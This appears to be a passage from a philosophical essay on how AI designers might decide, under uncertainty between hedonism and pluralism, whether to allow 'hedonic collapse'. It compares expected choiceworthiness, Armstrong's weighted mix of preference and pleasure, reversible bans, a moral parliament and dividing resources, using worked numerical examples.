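A suffering ceiling does not prevent hedonic collapse, so designers still have to decide whether an AI may let it happen, probably without knowing whether hedonism is true. It would be a mistake to forbid the collapse if hedonism is true, or to allow it if pluralism is true.

### An invented example

Suppose the best possible future scores 100 by whichever theory is true. If hedonism is true and designers forbid a collapse, the future scores 30, because people still enjoy much of their lives. That is a loss of 70. If pluralism is true and the world collapses into pleasure, it scores 5, a loss of 95. Suppose also that the designers' credence in hedonism, meaning how probable they think it is, is 0.2, and that they give pluralism the other 0.8. The expected losses are:

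forbidding: 0.2 × 70 = 14

allowing: 0.8 × 95 = 76

Forbidding is the better choice until their credence in hedonism reaches 95/165, or about 0.58. The 0.2 credence is already about twice hedonism's share in the 2020 survey of philosophers, though the share of philosophers who accept a view is not the probability that it is true.

The result depends at least as much on the loss of 95 as on the credence, and not every pluralist would accept that figure. It fits the view that pleasure is worth little without friendship or knowledge. A pluralist who simply adds up the goods would count all the pleasure in the collapsed world, and might put the loss at 15. Allowing the collapse would then have an expected loss of 12, and the designers should allow it even though they are 80 per cent sure that hedonism is false.

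Permission might also not lead to collapse, since many people would turn the change down. If it leads to collapse only one time in ten, the expected loss from permission falls to 7.6. The loss from a ban falls too, to 1.4, because nine times in ten the ban prevents nothing and the happiness a hedonist counts as lost would have been lost anyway. The gap shrinks from 62 to 6.2, but forbidding remains better however unlikely the collapse is.

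The verdict changes only if permission has some value of its own, such as relief for the man with burning pain or respect for people's choices about their own minds. If r is the chance of collapse, that value must exceed 62r, which is 6.2 when the chance is one in ten and 0.62 when it is one in a hundred. A defender of permission must therefore argue both that permission has this value and that collapse is unlikely.

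### Averaging over moral theories

The calculation treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about the weather, weighting each possibility by its probability. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reason to choose it. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates it with a woman who could tell a small lie to avoid some awkwardness. She has one-third credence in Kantian ethics, on which honesty scores 10 and the lie −100, and two-thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which they score 1 and 2. Honesty averages 4 and the lie −32, so under the rule she should be honest, although she thinks lying is probably right.

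If designers act on whichever theory is most likely, their choice depends on how they count theories, as Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose the 0.8 probability for pluralism is spread over eight different lists of goods, at 0.1 each. Hedonism, at 0.2, is then the most likely single theory, and designers would follow it while being 80 per cent sure that it is wrong.

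Averaging avoids this, but it works badly when a theory implies enormous stakes. Our hedonist might say that 70 is far too low and that, if the best use of resources would produce a thousand times as much pleasure as ordinary happy lives, the loss from forbidding is 70,000. A credence of about 0.14 per cent in her theory would then be enough for the designers to allow the collapse. A pluralist could reverse the verdict by answering that a free friendship is worth a million times more than anyone had supposed, so the designers' decision would depend on who named the largest number.

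In an extreme case from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure that he should, but has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The average for lying is therefore minus infinity, so the rule forbids it. The result would be worse in real life, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and then the rule can't recommend anything.

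They don't think Doug can avoid the problem by giving such theories no credence, since he can imagine evidence that would make him take them more seriously. Their main reply is that ordinary uncertainty, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, raises the same problem, so the best solution there will probably work here too. Baker doubts this. One popular solution limits how much any outcome can matter to a person, but a moral theory that adds up everyone's welfare has no such limit. If we invent a version with a limit, we then have two theories to be uncertain about, and the unlimited one can still dominate our decisions as long as it has any credence.

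*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* accepts that if you might care about something a huge amount, and might care about it only up to a point, then on average you should care about it a lot. The averaging rule behind this conclusion also implies that you should obey any strange theory that claims the stakes are high enough, which is a good reason to doubt the rule.

Designers could instead rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. In the example, both losses become 100, the expected losses are 20 and 80, and the verdict flips at a credence of 0.5. Rescaling removes the effect of the 70,000, but also that of the original 70 and 95. Baker objects that a rescaled rule leaves out the stakes, which were the reason for averaging.

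It also isn't clear that becoming more of a hedonist should make anyone think pleasure matters more. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Sophie, who gives her family's welfare extra weight but then begins to suspect that everyone counts equally. She could raise strangers to her family's level or lower her family to theirs, and they think the right choice depends on what led her to suspect this. Someone who moves towards hedonism because of debunking arguments has lost a reason to value friendship but hasn't gained a reason to value pleasure more. If a thousandfold increase in pleasure now looks overwhelmingly important to this person, it should have looked that way when they were a pluralist, unless they thought pleasure had limited value.

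### Armstrong's middle weights

In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, Armstrong avoids choosing between preference satisfaction and pleasure by giving the first a weight of q and the second a weight of 1 − q. He accepts any q from 5 to 95 per cent. At the upper end, people would get whatever they preferred unless it made them hugely miserable.

Armstrong sees danger only when q is near zero or one. If it is near zero, people are happy but their preferences no longer affect anything. If it is near one, they might always be miserable and still get what they prefer, as in some kinds of depression, where a person suffers but is unwilling to choose anything else. He expects people to disagree about the best q between these extremes, but thinks few would risk the survival of the universe to change it.

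To see when this works, suppose the AI has three options:

| Outcome | Preference | Pleasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Preference only | 1 | 0 | q |

The compromise scores highest for any q between 0.1 and 0.9, so designers don't need to set the weight precisely. But if the best available compromise scores only 0.4 on both counts, the AI will never choose it, because its score is 0.4 whatever q is, while at least one of the extremes always scores 0.5 or more. The AI would then choose pleasure only at q = 0.49 and preference only at 0.51, so a tiny change in the weight could switch it from one extreme to the other.

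Good compromises may also become harder to find as AI improves. Today the same holiday can both give someone pleasure and satisfy their preferences. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that a life optimised for pleasure will look less and less like one optimised for preferences, and may end up as undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it.

In the comments, Armstrong suggests that a "smooth min" might be better than a weighted mix. A plain minimum scores each outcome by the lower of its two numbers, so it would rank the 0.4 compromise above either extreme. But it would also rank 0.41 on both counts above 0.4 on one and 1 on the other, which gives up a great deal of pleasure for very little gain. A smooth minimum would reduce this effect.

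Neither version protects the non-hedonic goods directly, because the preference score counts whatever people want. If the AI changed the widow so that she wanted only to feel content, both parts of the score would favour contentment. To prevent this, the designers would have to count her earlier preferences or require a minimum level of the other goods.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, objected to the word "adequate". Suppose preference satisfaction is what matters, and lowering q from 100 to 5 per cent halves it. Dai pointed out that this would be as bad as a 50 per cent existential risk, meaning an even chance of losing all the future's value. A future can therefore seem pleasant enough and still have only half the value it could have had. He also asked why 5 per cent was far enough from zero if zero was a disaster.

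Armstrong admitted that his case was "handwavy", but he rejected the first supposition. He thought that humans have some of each kind of preference, and that these are too poorly defined for any particular q to be the true one. He added that people mind losing something they value more than they enjoy gaining it, so every preference should get some weight. Following a formal system that implied one extreme was correct would mean rejecting the preferences people actually have, and he saw no reason to do that.

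This is a reasonable answer if there is no correct theory of wellbeing beyond what people care about. It doesn't help someone who thinks there is one, because people's attachment to a mixture could then be a mistake. Dai's comparison also depends on what "half the value" means. Moorhouse and MacAskill define one future as more than twice as good as another if a gamble with equal chances of the better future and extinction is better than getting the worse future for certain. If Armstrong is right that few people would gamble the universe over q, then most people's own judgments imply that the acceptable outcomes differ in value by much less than a factor of two. But a hedonist, or a strict pluralist, thinks those judgments may be wrong.

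### Keeping the choice reversible

Designers could forbid a collapse for now and let later generations reconsider. In the example, suppose the hedonist's loss of 70 builds up evenly over a thousand years, so that a 50-year ban costs her 3.5. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that by then people will have found out which theory is true, and that otherwise they keep the ban. The expected loss is:

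0.1 × (0.2 × 3.5) + 0.9 × 14 ≈ 12.7

That is a little better than the 14 for a permanent ban. Most of the benefit depends on learning whether hedonism is right, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can be better or worse off, concludes that we may never know. If we don't, a temporary ban that is renewed forever is as bad for a hedonist as a permanent one.

For a pluralist, the danger is that people lift the ban by mistake. If pluralism is true, each percentage point of that risk adds 0.76 to the expected loss, so a risk of about 1.8 per cent cancels the whole benefit. That margin is small if the voters have talked to persuasive AI systems all their lives. The hedge would be worth much more if people had a better chance of learning the truth, or if the designers could keep AI systems from steering the vote.

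Bans can also outlast the reasons for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a possible catastrophe in which a broadly liberal society bans the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Setting a fixed date for reconsidering would reduce both this risk and the risk of value lock-in.

An open future is not neutral between everyone's values either. A hedonist who is sure of her theory would regret every year that options were kept open. A review of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book, notes that openness and flexibility are themselves contested values, which later generations might regret, though it calls keeping options open the most prudent choice.

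If designers reverse the arrangement and permit changes that wear off, the drawbacks for each view change. A pluralist has to accept that some people will spend years without their attachments, and a hedonist that contented people will keep returning to ordinary unhappiness so that they can decide again.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested another way to handle moral uncertainty, as a metaphor rather than an exact solution. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and we do what the parliament decides. In our example, hedonism would get 20 of the 100 seats and pluralism 80.

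Under ordinary majority voting, the 80 pluralist delegates would ignore the 20 hedonists. Newberry and Ord instead have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. If nobody compromised, there would be a 20 per cent chance of collapse and an 80 per cent chance of a ban. The hedonists would expect a score of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44, and the pluralists 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 81. Both sides should therefore accept a compromise that scores 60 for hedonists and 90 for pluralists. Pearce's plan to make everyone happier without changing their aims might be such a compromise, if it works.

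Simple averaging would reject the same compromise, because the compromise has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, slightly more than the 14 for a ban. The parliament gives a minority theory more protection than averaging does. It also resists exaggeration, since a hedonist who claims a loss of 70,000 still has only 20 delegates.

The parliament's delegates won't accept every compromise, though. If pleasure and preference have equal numbers of delegates, the lottery between Armstrong's two extremes would give each side 0.5 on average, so neither side should accept a compromise worth 0.4 to it unless it strongly dislikes risk.

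The lottery is also odd because it never takes place. Newberry and Ord would have the delegates bargain in the belief that it will, but then choose the option with the most votes, because a real lottery could pick one that almost nobody supported. The pluralists therefore give up 10 points to avoid a danger that doesn't exist, and would vote for the ban if they knew this. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know, but real citizens would soon notice that the lottery never happens.

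A more serious defect is that the parliament's verdicts can form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. An AI that consulted its parliament about one decision at a time could make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. Putting all the decisions to a single vote would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord regard some such defect as almost unavoidable for a method that resists fanaticism. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must be too reckless, too timid or inconsistent in this way.

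### Dividing the resources

A more literal compromise is to divide resources among the theories. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* examines a rule under which each share is spent as its theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it. They use bargaining between theories to justify making each theory's share proportional to one's credence in it.

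In the example, hedonists would get a fifth of all resources and pluralists the rest. If value grows in proportion to resources, the hedonist future scores 44 and the pluralist one 81, exactly the averages from the lottery, but now for certain:

| Arrangement | Score if hedonism is true | Score if pluralism is true | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 30 | 100 | 14 |
| Bargained compromise | 60 | 90 | 16 |
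| Resources split 20 to 80 | 44 | 81 | 26.4 |
| Collapse | 100 | 5 | 76 |

The split is safe in that it doesn't lose nearly everything under either theory, but its expected loss is almost twice that of a ban. A single designer who only wanted to minimise expected loss would therefore not choose it. The split loses 19 points if pluralism is true and 56 if hedonism is true. The loss under hedonism is larger because four-fifths of the world goes to lives with much less pleasure than they might have had.

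The case is better when the shares belong to people instead of theories. A community of hedonists might have a claim to its own resources whatever the rest of us think of its philosophy. People can also trade with each other. *Stratified Utopia* suggests giving each kind of resource to the values that give it the most weight. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible doesn't mind whether it occurs here or in a distant galaxy, while a pluralist who loves particular people and places may care mostly about Earth. Each could then get nearly everything she wants. This works less well if the pluralist also wants the galaxies full of friendship and art.

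Dividing resources can waste them if people don't cooperate afterwards. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research organisation Forethought, imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it with copies of themselves or with something everyone values. Suppose a person gets 1 unit of value from a galaxy of her own copies, and 0.00001 from each galaxy devoted to the shared good. Acting alone, she chooses the copies. If all million people agreed to switch, each would get 10 units. Forethought suggests hedonium as one possible shared good, but few pluralists would agree to that. They and hedonists might settle on happy people with friends, though hedonists would still think hedonium was better.

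Even the bargains MacAskill and Moorhouse put their hope in would work only under the right conditions, one of which is that both sides keep their promises. After a collapse, nobody in the hedonists' community would care about keeping a promise for its own sake, so an AI would probably have to enforce the agreement.

It would also have to decide what to do about the community's children. A pluralist who gave up a fifth of the universe's resources can still object to the father who wanted his daughter altered.
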